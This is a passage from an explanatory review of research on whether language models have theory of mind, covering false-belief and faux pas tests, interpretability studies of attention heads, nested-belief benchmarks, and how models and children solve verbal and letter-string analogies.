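Ullman assumed that his changes wouldn't matter to anyone with theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, checked this by giving similar altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Both people and models had made almost no mistakes on standard false-belief stories, including newly written ones.

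Some of Ullman's wording may cause mistakes. His cat stories say that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. This seems contradictory in the version where Mark has told John about the move and John believes him. The version about Mark says that neither of them knows what happened while they were away, although Mark moved the cat himself. A reader might sensibly take these sentences as hints that the character is mistaken.

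How much we learn from a failure therefore depends on how well people do with the same text. Suppose 80 in 100 systems without theory of mind would miss an altered story. If 5 in 100 systems with theory of mind would also miss it, a miss multiplies the odds that a system lacks theory of mind by 16. If 40 in 100 of them would miss it, a miss only doubles the odds.

If a model reliably fails a clear altered story, its success on the standard story doesn't extend to that case. The failure alone doesn't show whether the model missed something about belief, misunderstood the scene or followed a misleading sentence. It also doesn't show that the model used a shortcut on the standard story, since people who fail an altered story may well have reasoned about belief in the original. Pi's group could say more because they changed one step at a time.

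Strachan and colleagues found both kinds of misleading score in another test, which uses stories about faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that the curtains in Jill's room are horrible, not realizing that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful. But when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't give enough information, which they scored as wrong.

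The researchers then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered every such question correctly. It had been able to work out the answer before, but was too cautious to commit to it.

Llama 2, a Meta model, beat people on the original faux pas test, where the right answer is always that the speaker didn't know. The researchers then wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know, and others that gave no clue either way. GPT-4 and people adjusted their answers, but Llama 2 responded to the two new versions in much the same way. For every story, it also answered that someone had made an offensive remark. Its high score on the original test came at least partly from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know, which the test couldn't detect because that answer was always right.

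### What it means to have a theory of mind

Ullman argued that a theory-of-mind test can be valid for children, who have had far less language to learn from than a model, and still be a poor test of models. He therefore rejected the dilemma raised by Kosinski's results, that either a model that passes the tests has theory of mind or the tests don't measure it.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, illustrate this with the mirror test. A child or animal that touches its forehead after seeing a red dot there in a mirror seems to recognize itself. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognizes itself or that the test is useless for children.

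They argue that much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. People infer mental states *M* from someone's actions, using a mental process *f*. A model infers *M′* using its own process, *f′*. Some researchers credit the model with theory of mind if *M′* matches *M*, so that it gives the answers people give. Others also require *f′* to match *f*, so that it reaches those answers in the same way. The robot in the mirror test matches the behavior but not the process.

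This distinction explains only part of the dispute. If a model answers wrongly about a transparent bag and people answer correctly, their behavior also differs. Kosinski and Ullman therefore also disagreed about how many kinds of story a model must handle before its answers count as matching people's.

Researchers can study the process by looking inside a model. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found parts of a model that responded to false photographs as well as false beliefs.

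### Stories written by a program

Ullman didn't turn his alterations into a large test set, because developers could train models on it. A model could then pass by learning more and more special cases without being able to reason about belief. His eight alterations have been public since 2023, so a new model that passes them may have been trained on text about them.

Melanie Sclar and colleagues instead built ExploreToM, a program that generates new stories. As Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, the program strings together simple actions. For example, Anne and Beth enter a kitchen, and Beth salts an apple, leaves, and texts Charles about it. The program records what each character has seen or heard, so it can also generate questions, such as whether Anne knows that the apple is salted, and their correct answers.

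Sclar's group had the program search for stories that models would find difficult. On some types of story, GPT-4o answered as few as 9 percent of the questions correctly. Because the search selected for difficulty, this figure is a poor guide to how GPT-4o would do on an ordinary story. It does show that GPT-4o could hardly keep track of who knew what in whole types of story.

Newer models did much better on stories from a similar generator, though Slater's group didn't search for difficult ones. The group sorted the questions into sets, each about one situation involving at least one false belief, and a model had to answer every question in a set correctly to pass it. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84 percent of the sets and GPT-5 passed 77 percent, compared with 7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model. The stories didn't include changes like Ullman's transparent bag, so the scores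 don't show whether the newer models would handle such changes.

Other research suggests that a model can answer correctly even when its picture of what people believe is confused. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed another with the same logic. Its predictions of what people would do were also often inconsistent with the beliefs it attributed to them.

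In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models list the beliefs of everyone in a story instead of answering one question. Suppose Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket while Bob is out. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly say that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob doesn't know about the move, so he should think Alice believes the ball is still in the box.

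The best model in this test scored 62 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and incorrect beliefs. But the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the answer key after checking its work on 21 stories that people had labeled. Some of the apparent mistakes may just be differences from Claude's answers.

### From answering to acting

A person who understands false beliefs can use that understanding to surprise a friend or hide a present. Slater's group tested whether models could do something similar by giving each one a goal, such as making Olivia believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model could move people and objects between rooms but couldn't tell anyone anything. One solution is to bring Olivia into the kitchen while the machine is there, send her out, and move the machine to the lobby.

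Each goal had matching questions about a story in which the same situation had already come about, so the researchers could compare how well a model answered with how well it acted. The table covers the 440 goals that involved false beliefs. The last two columns show how often a model achieved a goal when it had answered the matching questions correctly and when it had not.

| Model | Answered correctly | Achieved the goal | Achieved it when answers were right | Achieved it when answers were wrong |
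| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |

These four models rank in the opposite order when judged by their actions instead of their answers. Gemini and the two Claude models often failed to act correctly even when they had answered correctly. These failures don't necessarily mean that they misunderstood belief, because acting also required them to plan several steps and achieve every part of a goal at once.

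GPT-5 did about as well at carrying out tasks as at answering questions, but it often succeeded at one where it failed at the other. It achieved nearly three-quarters of the goals whose questions it had answered incorrectly, so a researcher who used only the questions would have underestimated it. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to carry out tasks may make them better at problems presented as tasks.

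GPT-5 also did better than the 40 people who tried the task, though the people used a click-and-drag display and the models worked in text. GPT-5's success rate varied more than people's from one setting to another, such as a hospital or a wedding reception, which is some evidence that its performance still depended partly on a story's surface details.

Games can also test whether a model uses what it infers about others. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. A computer program played the employer and adapted to the player's choices, so players could earn more by anticipating its next move. GPT-5 earned about as much as people, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned less.

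When the researchers had these three models predict the employer's move before choosing their own, all three earned more, and GPT-4.1 caught up with people. GPT-4.1's predictions were right more often than chance, which supports the idea that it could predict the employer's move all along and only needed a reminder. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse than chance even though its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points.

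## Controls that show how false-belief questions are solved

A model can answer false-belief stories correctly without using anything specific to minds. If John doesn't see the cat being moved out of the basket, he will look for it there, but a model could reach that answer just by keeping an old record of the scene separate from the current facts. True-belief controls detect a model that treats every character as mistaken, but a model that passes them could still be reasoning about an old record rather than a mind. Telling the two apart requires a story with an outdated record that isn't anyone's belief.

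### An outdated photograph

Zaitchik-Samet (1989) devised such a story for preschoolers in *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* and published it the next year under the name Zaitchik. Psychologists call it the false-photograph task. In one of her puppet shows, Bert puts Rubber Duckie on the bed and takes an instant photo. Ernie then moves Rubber Duckie to the bathtub. The experimenter holds up the photo with its back to the child and asks, "In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie?"

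Like John's belief, the photo records where something was and doesn't change when the thing moves. To answer correctly, the child has to ignore the current location and use the old one, just as in a false-belief story, but doesn't need to know anything about how people form beliefs. This makes the photo a more precise control than a true-belief story, because it keeps the conflict between the record and the facts without involving a mind.

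Young children did worse on questions about photographs than on questions about beliefs, which suggests that misunderstanding minds was not the only reason they failed false-belief stories. Three-year-olds answered 54 percent of the belief questions and 46 percent of the photograph questions correctly, and four-year-olds answered 89 and 67 percent.

Zaitchik-Samet tested whether the children had lost track of the two objects, using a "gizmo," a tube with a rod across it. The child dropped in one toy and pulled the rod, so the toy slid into a hidden compartment. With the rod back in place, a second toy stayed at the top. Three-year-olds gave the right locations 70 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On matching photograph questions, they were right only 25 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Zaitchik-Samet concluded that the children struggled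 with representations that conflict with reality, whether those are beliefs or pictures.

Similar scores don't prove that children solve both tasks in the same way. Perner, Leekam and colleagues, in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, gave both tasks to 66 children and also found similar averages. But 21 children passed both, hardly more than the 18 or 19 expected if the tasks were unrelated. In a version with drawings, pointing to the back of the picture while asking the question raised correct answers from 53 to 94 percent. Drawing attention to the person with the false belief did not help in this way. Perner's group concluded that many children had been unsure whether the question was about the picture or the real scene, which isn't the difficulty they have with beliefs.

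*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* notes that autistic children, and deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign, reliably pass the photograph task but struggle with false beliefs. This difference does not by itself show that understanding beliefs takes something extra, because the tasks are not equivalent. The photograph is out of date but correctly records an earlier moment, whereas John's belief is about where the cat is now, and it is wrong.

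*Social cognitive impairment and autism* (Leekam, 2016) describes a control that is closer to the false-belief test. A signpost points to the playground, where an ice cream van is parked. The van drives to the church, and the child has to say where the signpost shows the van to be. Like a false belief, the sign is wrong about where the van is now. Autistic children did poorly on the signpost question as well as on false-belief questions, so their difficulty may extend beyond reasoning about minds.

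Brain researchers have relied heavily on the photograph control. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* found 15 imaging studies that compared false-belief stories with stories about outdated photographs. A region near the back of the brain's right side responds much more to the false-belief stories. Many researchers take this as a sign that the brain has mechanisms specialized for thinking about minds.

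### Swapping one part of a model between prompts

Sahin and colleagues looked for specialized machinery of this kind in language models. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and repeated some of the work on Google's Gemma-2-27B-it. Their prompts covered beliefs, photographs and short programs in the Python language:

| | The record is outdated | The record is up to date |
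| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. She would go to Elm Avenue. | Alice sees Bob move the truck. She would go to Juniper Lane. |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture before the move. It shows Elm Avenue. | The photographer takes the picture after the move. It shows Juniper Lane. |
| Code | *b* is a copy of list *a*. The program changes an item in *a* from R to S. The item in *b* is still R. | *b* is a second name for list *a*. After the same change, the item in *b* is S. |

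The code prompts contain no people, pictures or story. A copied list resembles a photograph, since later changes to the original don't affect it.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer contains many attention heads. A head is a small component that selects information from earlier words and passes it on to later steps. Qwen has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 in all. To find out what one head contributes, Sahin's group swapped its output between two prompts:

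1. They ran the model on one prompt and saved the head's output at the last step before the answer.
2. They ran the model on a second prompt, but replaced that head's output with the saved one.
3. They measured how far the model's preference shifted from one possible answer to the other.

Suppose that in the first prompt the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses it. In the second, the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and Alice sees it. She would go to Elm Avenue in both cases. If a head carries only the answer, "Elm Avenue," replacing its output in the second prompt with its output from the first should make no difference. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is outdated, the swap should push the model toward Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in the second prompt. Juniper Lane is the wrong answer to both prompts, so the head can't have copied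 it from the first one.

Sahin's group also made pairs of prompts in which the correct answer changed but the record's status didn't. Swaps between these prompts identify heads that help retrieve the answer itself.

The two kinds of swap identified largely different heads. In Qwen, the heads that responded to an outdated record were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that retrieved the answer were in layers 36 to 46. When both the status and the answer differed between prompts, the sum of a head's two separate effects predicted its combined effect, with a correlation of 0.98 across all heads. Gemma showed the same arrangement.

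Sahin's group then compared the heads that mattered for beliefs with those that mattered for photographs and code. Across Qwen's 1,920 heads, the effects of swapping in an outdated record correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.87 between beliefs and code, and 0.85 between photographs and code. The model used much the same heads to handle Alice's belief and a copied list.

### Making an outdated record count as current

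Two tasks could use the same heads in different ways, so Sahin's group tested whether the signal from one task would work in another. They chose 22 heads that responded to outdated beliefs and calculated how each head's average output differed between outdated and up-to-date records. Adding this difference to the heads' output, a technique called steering, should make the model treat an outdated record as current, or a current one as outdated.

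The table shows how far each difference shifted the model toward the other answer, as a percentage of the shift produced by the task's own difference.

| Questions about | Difference taken from beliefs | From photographs | From code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

The signal taken from photographs changed answers about beliefs at least as strongly as the signal taken from beliefs did. Scrambling the differences among the same heads had almost no effect. Transfer between code and photographs was weaker, which suggests that the tasks share only part of their processing.

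In these stories the outdated answer is always the place mentioned first, so the heads might just carry an instruction to choose the first place. Sahin's group tested this with code, where they could keep the position of the correct answer fixed. Swapping the heads' outputs still worked nearly as well.

Another steering experiment by Sahin's group had less clear results. They added a strong "outdated" signal at a single point late in the model. On true-belief stories, Qwen's accuracy fell from 93 to 64 percent, compared with 78 percent or higher after control changes of the same size. When they subtracted the signal from false-belief stories, accuracy fell only from 97 to 94 percent, about the same as with the controls. The retrieval heads shifted toward the current location, but the model still usually gave the old one, so it may have had another way of reaching the answer.

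On these tasks, the models therefore use a general mechanism for detecting that a representation has diverged from the world. The mechanism isn't a memorized false-belief story, because such a story wouldn't help with a Python list. Sahin's group also didn't find it to be specific to minds, though they don't rule out further steps that are specific to belief. They allow that the model might be following a very abstract template, since all the prompts have the same simple structure.

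"Diverged" may also be too strong a word for what the heads detect. In one set of programs, a copied list differed from the original, but not in the item that the question asked about. The heads' output still depended on whether the list was a copy, but did not detectably depend on whether that item had changed. The limitation that Leekam describes also applies to both photographs and copied lists, because neither is wrong about the present. A version with signposts would test whether the mechanism covers records that are false as well as old.

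*Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for studying how models work, reports "belief heads" in Pythia, a family of openly available models. Disabling some of these heads disrupts answers about what another person believes. These heads could perform one of the belief-specific steps that Sahin's group left open. Caution is warranted, though, because the general-purpose heads that Sahin's group found would also have looked like belief heads if the group had used only stories about Alice.

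### How much patterns in language explain

A mechanism that works on one set of stories may not work reliably on others. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models whose weights are public on 12 stories, each in 16 versions. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. The versions varied whether the first character saw the move, which place was mentioned first and which was mentioned last. They ended either with "David thinks the wine is in the" or with a sentence about where David looks. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word.

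Only 14 of the 41 models were reliably more likely to choose the old location when the character had missed the move. The models averaged 56 percent correct, where guessing would give 50. The best reached 74.5 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for 613 people who each completed one passage. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

The sample included models from the same Qwen family as the one Sahin's group studied. That model had answered over 90 percent of the group's simple stories correctly, so even a real mechanism for outdated records evidently doesn't guarantee success on every false-belief story.

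Trott's group also wanted to know how much of people's behavior could come from patterns in language. They used each model's probabilities to predict people's answers, then added whether the character had seen the move as a second predictor. If patterns in language fully explained people's answers, and the model had learned those patterns, the second predictor should not have helped, but it improved the predictions for every model.

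By contrast, the models matched people in their response to the word "thinks." Both were more likely to choose the old location after "David thinks" than after "David looks." People often say that someone "thinks" something when it may be untrue, so a learner could pick up this association from text. The effect in people was close to the middle of the models' range. Language patterns could therefore be enough to explain how people respond to "thinks," but in these models they weren't enough to explain how people respond to what a character has seen.

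This result doesn't set a limit on what a model can learn from text. Trott's group left out the leading commercial models, whose training is secret. Seven larger open models also scored below people, at 58 to 73 percent, but their answers all changed with what the character had seen.

### Counting the events behind a nested belief

The questions so far are about one person's belief. Researchers make them harder by asking what one person thinks another person thinks, and usually rate the difficulty by counting the people in the chain. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this count can be misleading, because a single event may be enough to answer the question.

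Take the question "Where does Nora think Omar thinks Priya thinks the key is?" Here are two stories it could follow.

In the shared story, Priya moves the key from a hook to a drawer while Nora and Omar are in the room. Each of the three knows that the others saw the move.

The separate story starts the same way. Priya leaves, and Nora and Omar move the key to a shelf together. Then Omar leaves too, and Nora puts the key in her pocket. Nobody returns or tells anyone else.

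The effective order, as You's group call it, comes from splitting the question into successive parts, starting with the first person and adding one person at a time, and finding the latest event that settles the answer for each part.

| Part of the question | Shared story | Separate story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where does Nora think the key is? | Event 1: drawer | Event 3: pocket |
| Where does Nora think Omar thinks it is? | Event 1: drawer | Event 2: shelf |
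| Where does Nora think Omar thinks Priya thinks it is? | Event 1: drawer | Event 1: drawer |
| Effective order | 1 | 3 |

In symbols, if a question names *k* people and *s*ⱼ is the latest event that settles the part with the first *j* of them, then

*r* = the number of different events among *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ.

The effective order *r* is at least 1 and at most *k*. When it equals *k*, the question has full effective order.

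The answer to the whole question is "drawer" in both stories. Someone who ignored all three people and just gave the key's location would be right in the shared story but would wrongly answer "pocket" in the separate one.

Full effective order doesn't block every shortcut. If Nora had put the key back in the drawer instead of her pocket, *r* would still be 3, but the key's real location would again be the right answer. You's group therefore check separately for answers that coincide.

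The separate story also requires more than the mechanism that Sahin's group found. The drawer and the shelf are both old locations, so a signal that a belief is outdated doesn't distinguish between them. The model also has to keep track of who believes what. Sahin's group leaves nested beliefs and cases with more than two possible locations for later work.

You's group audited the most deeply nested questions in three earlier tests:

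| Test | People in the chain | Average effective order | Questions with full effective order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

In Hi-ToM, only 3 of the 120 questions with four people had full effective order. For 85 percent of the 120, the right answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter part of the question. A high score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can follow four layers of belief. But questions with low effective order can still be hard. ExploreToM has the lowest average effective order of the three, and GPT-4o did very badly on some of its stories.

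### Scores when every layer counts

You's group wrote HopToM, a new test with 1,000 questions of full effective order. The table gives the percentage of questions that two recent models and people answered correctly. "Direct" means the researchers asked for an answer without first asking for reasoning. The step-by-step scores cover only the half of the questions that followed prose stories, while the direct scores also cover the half that followed dialogues.

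| | 1 person | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct | 92 | 62 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol, step by step | 94 | 58 | 52 | 42 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, direct | 69.5 | 33 | 42.5 | 16 | 21.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, step by step | 93 | 59 | 56 | 49 | 41 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The small rise from four people to five in some rows may come from a pattern in the stories. The event that determines the answer to the longest question tends to be one of the earliest, so a model that names an early location will sometimes be right.

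The human scores come from only 20 adults, who each read three stories and couldn't look back at them while answering. They had to remember the events as well as reason about them, so the comparison doesn't show that the models are better at this reasoning than people. The adults' mistakes do show that failing a four-person question is poor evidence that someone lacks theory of mind.

People also benefited from shortcuts. They correctly answered 41.7 percent of control questions that named four people but allowed a simpler solution, compared with 6.7 percent of questions that required following all four layers of belief. A researcher who used only the controls would have greatly overestimated how well these people could follow that many layers.

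Claude scored 69.5 percent when answering directly about one person, and step-by-step reasoning raised this to 93 percent, which suggests that nesting wasn't its only problem. The answer format mattered even more. When You's group offered seven options instead of asking for a free answer, Claude's accuracy across the prose stories rose from 34 to 92 percent, while GPT-6 Sol's barely changed. Options can give clues and let a model eliminate wrong answers, so 92 percent may be too high, but 34 percent is clearly a poor estimate of what Claude could do. Longer reasoning also helped. With extended thinking, the four leading models in the study averaged 60.5 percent on four-person questions and 57.9 percent on five-person ones.

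You's group examined two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, to see where direct answers went wrong. On full-order questions about two or more people, each model got only 10 percent right when no shortcut gave the correct answer. When a shortcut did give the correct answer, Gemma got 64 percent right and Qwen got 56 percent. On four-person questions, 75 percent of Gemma's wrong answers and half of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter part of the question, like answering "shelf" in the separate story.

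The researchers then blocked the models from using one paragraph of a story at a time. When a model had answered correctly, blocking the paragraph with the deciding event made that answer far less likely. When it had given the answer to a shorter part of the question, blocking that paragraph made almost no difference, and the paragraph that settled the shorter part usually mattered most. In these cases, the models had found an event relevant to the wrong person's view.

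This suggests dividing the work, as a method called HopTrace does. The model first lists each event, who saw it, and who knew that they saw it. An ordinary computer program then looks up the event that settles the question. With this method, the four leading models averaged 77 percent accuracy on the prose stories, up from 55 percent with step-by-step reasoning. On a smaller set of 90 questions, the program got every answer right when the researchers supplied correct lists, so the remaining errors there came from the models' lists. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well when they did the lookup themselves. They could usually use the different views once they had written them down, so much of their earlier difficulty was evidently in keeping those views apart while answering.

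## Analogies solved by relation or by word association

A four-year-old asked to finish "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to ..." may say "egg," which is simply something that goes with chickens. Older children and adults usually say "chicken coop," because they work out what connects a horse to a stable and look for the same connection. In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) describe this as a gradual shift between about ages four and eight.

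A child who says "egg" may still be able to think about relations. Eye-tracking studies have found that children up to about eight tend to look first at the third word, here "chicken," and sometimes ignore the first two. They do better when the task makes them start with the first pair. Even three-year-olds can solve picture analogies if they know the things shown and understand the instructions.

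Johnson's group tested whether language models also solve analogies by association. They used records from a Dutch online learning game in which 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had solved 872 analogies. The children chose from five answers, all associated with the third word in some way. The group gave the same problems, in Dutch, to eight models, ranging from small ones that fill in missing words to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All eight did at least as well as the children overall, and the best three did about as well as adults.

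### Half an analogy

One problem in the game was "pan is to cooking as pen is to ...," and the answer was "writing." Suppose the other choices were "ink," "paper," "pencil" and "desk." Someone who works out that a pan is for cooking will look for what a pen is for and choose "writing." But someone who never reads the first half may also choose it, because they associate pens with writing. So we can't tell from a right answer to this problem whether someone used the relation or word association.

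Johnson's group therefore deleted the first half of each analogy and asked only, for example, "Pen is to what?" For each model, they then removed the problems it got right this way and scored it again on the rest, with the full analogies restored. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Full analogy | Third word only | Full analogy, remaining problems | 12-year-olds, same remaining problems |
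| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 60 | 80 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 58 | 76 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84 | 62 | 73 | 40 |
| Aya | 67 | 49 | 54 | 49 |
| XLM-V | 59 | 28 | 51 | 55 |
| Command-R | 57 | 42 | 50 | 53 |
| RobBERT | 56 | 29 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-3 | 55 | 31 | 47 | 52 |

The models' scores fell by 5 to 13 points, and Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association, as young children do. The third-word test can't establish this, because a solver that can get the answer from one word may still use the relation when it has all three. Adults got 57 percent of the problems right from the third word alone, about as many as the best models, but this doesn't show that adults ignore the rest of an analogy.

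The remaining problems are more informative, because on each of them the third word alone had led the model to a wrong answer. Claude got 80 percent of these right once it had the first pair, so it must have been using that pair. The figures also imply that it got about 90 percent right on the problems it could solve from one word, so it did only about ten points better where association helped. Seven-year-olds got 15 percent of Claude's remaining problems right, which is worse than guessing and suggests that a tempting wrong word drew them in. (The game matched problems to each child's ability, so the children's percentages are less direct than the models'.)

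Wrong choices strongly associated with the third word misled the children and most of the models, but had no detectable effect on Claude. Association therefore seems a better explanation of the weaker models' answers than of Claude's. When the models made mistakes, they mostly chose different wrong answers than the children did. GPT-4o's and Gemini's mistakes looked somewhat more like adults' mistakes, though only about four adults answered each problem.

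A stricter control would keep the third word and the choices the same and change the first pair:

| First pair | Relation | Answer for "chicken" | A solver that always says "egg" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horse, stable | Where it lives | Coop | Wrong |
| Cow, milk | Food it gives people | Egg | Right |
| Dog, puppy | Its young | Chick | Wrong |

A solver that gets all three right is at least using the first pair. But it might still pick "coop" because that is the choice that goes best with both "stable" and "chicken." To detect this, the test would need to offer a word that is strongly associated with both but has the wrong relation to "chicken."

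Newer models do well on word analogies even when they have to generate the answer. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), completions from five of six models, including GPT-5-mini, got higher average ratings than people's. For "novice is to inexperience as child is to ...," people most often answered "youth," while models produced "immaturity," which raters preferred. A novice lacks experience and a child lacks maturity, so in this case people's usual answer looks more like a word association.

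### Letters instead of words

Letters have fewer associations than words, which makes them useful for testing analogies. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed problems like this one in the 1980s:

a b c d → a b c e

i j k l → ?

Most people answer "i j k m," because the last letter has moved one step along the alphabet. Someone could also reasonably answer "i j k e," if they took the rule to be to put an "e" at the end.

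Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a new set of these problems to GPT-3 and 57 UCLA undergraduates. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students', so if the students had solved half the problems, GPT-3 would have solved about 64 percent. GPT-3 also did well on many problems that required applying a rule from letters to words, such as "p q r → p q s; cold cool warm → ?", where the answer ends in "hot." Webb and colleagues concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model without direct training.

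The alphabet is itself a very strong association, though. The letter "m" follows "l" so often in training text that a model may produce the "m" in "i j k m" from that association alone. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues described a general method for detecting this. They changed an assumption that normally holds in a task and called the result a "counterfactual task." In base 9 arithmetic, for example, the digits stop at 8, so 5 + 4 is written 10. A model that has learned how addition works should still answer correctly, while one that has learned only the usual sums should fail.

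Damian Hodel and Jevin West applied the idea to letter strings in *Response* (2023). They used a scrambled alphabet, and GPT-3 did worse. Lewis and Mitchell ran a larger comparison, with 263 people and three OpenAI models, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the whole alphabet with a list of symbols. In one alphabet, "b" and "u" traded places, so "u" followed "a" and "b" followed "t."

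In a reordered alphabet, if "c d e f" becomes "c d e g," then "q r s t" should become "q r s b." A solver that relies on the ordinary alphabet will say "q r s u."

On the simplest problems, people averaged 75 percent across all the alphabets, compared with 49 percent for GPT-3, 45 percent for GPT-4 and 35 percent for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar, and worst with symbols.

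The difference was much smaller on harder problems. When the second string also differed from the first in some other way, such as running backward, people averaged only 36 percent and GPT-3 got 33 percent. GPT-3's figure excludes the symbol problems, which people found especially hard. People could therefore handle a new alphabet only when the rules were simple, at least among participants who had 20 to 30 minutes for 14 problems.

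Lewis and Mitchell found another sign of fragility when GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was analogous to a given one. In one problem, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them and is disappointed. In the matching story, a girl suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the wrong choice, the same girl finds that the records cost too much and then decides that they are probably boring. In Webb and colleagues' data, GPT-4 chose correctly on 16 of 18 such problems when the matching story came first, but on only 11 when it came second. The order of the choices doesn't change the causal relations in the stories, so it would not affect a method that relied only on those relations.

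### Was it the counting?

Webb's group answered the critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024). They argued that solving analogies in a scrambled alphabet also requires finding each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to be bad at counting, so they might understand the analogy but get a letter's position wrong.

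To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short computer programs. In one of its problems, the scrambled alphabet began "x y l k w b f z t n," and the next eight letters were "j r q a h v g m." GPT-4 had to complete this pattern:

q a h v → q a h m

k w b f → ?

GPT-4 wrote a program that looked up the letters' positions. The letter "v" is 16th in this alphabet and "m" is 18th, so the last letter had moved two places. GPT-4 then replaced "f," the seventh letter, with the ninth and correctly answered "k w b t." Nobody had told it to write a program or look at positions.

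With this tool, GPT-4 did about as well as people. Judging from its reported errors, it got 40 of 60 problems right when the letters were one step apart and 30 of 60 when they were two steps apart. Without the tool, it did significantly worse than people. Even with the tool, it got nine out of ten wrong on one type of two-step problem, and in those nine it had not used a program to measure the step, which also supports the counting explanation.

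Of its 50 remaining errors, 23 followed another valid rule. Suppose "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w" in the alphabet above. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect. Applied to "h r q a j," sorting gives "j r q a h" and swapping gives "h a q r j." Only the first matches the answer key. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39 percent of people's errors also followed a valid alternative rule.

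However, the comparison has a serious weakness. Webb and colleagues instructed the version without the tool to give only the answer, while the version with the tool could reason at length first. The improvement might have come from the programs, the extra reasoning or both. There is also some evidence that difficulty with counting is not the whole explanation. Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet. Most of the simple problems required little more than that, though a model might manage one such step and still fail to combine several.

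Even if the explanation is right, the program made the problem easier by turning an unfamiliar alphabet into the numbers 12, 13, 14 and 15, a very familiar sequence. GPT-4 then only had to solve the analogy in numbers, so one could object that the program did the hard part. But GPT-4 first had to see that positions mattered, which is a large part of understanding the problem.

### Children and secret codes

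Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, made the problems easy enough for children. They tested 42 Dutch children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four models on five problems in each of three alphabets. The first was the ordinary alphabet. The second was Greek, which the researchers told the children was a secret code. The third was a list of keyboard symbols beginning with an asterisk, an at sign and a percent sign. The rules were the same in all three alphabets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

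| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
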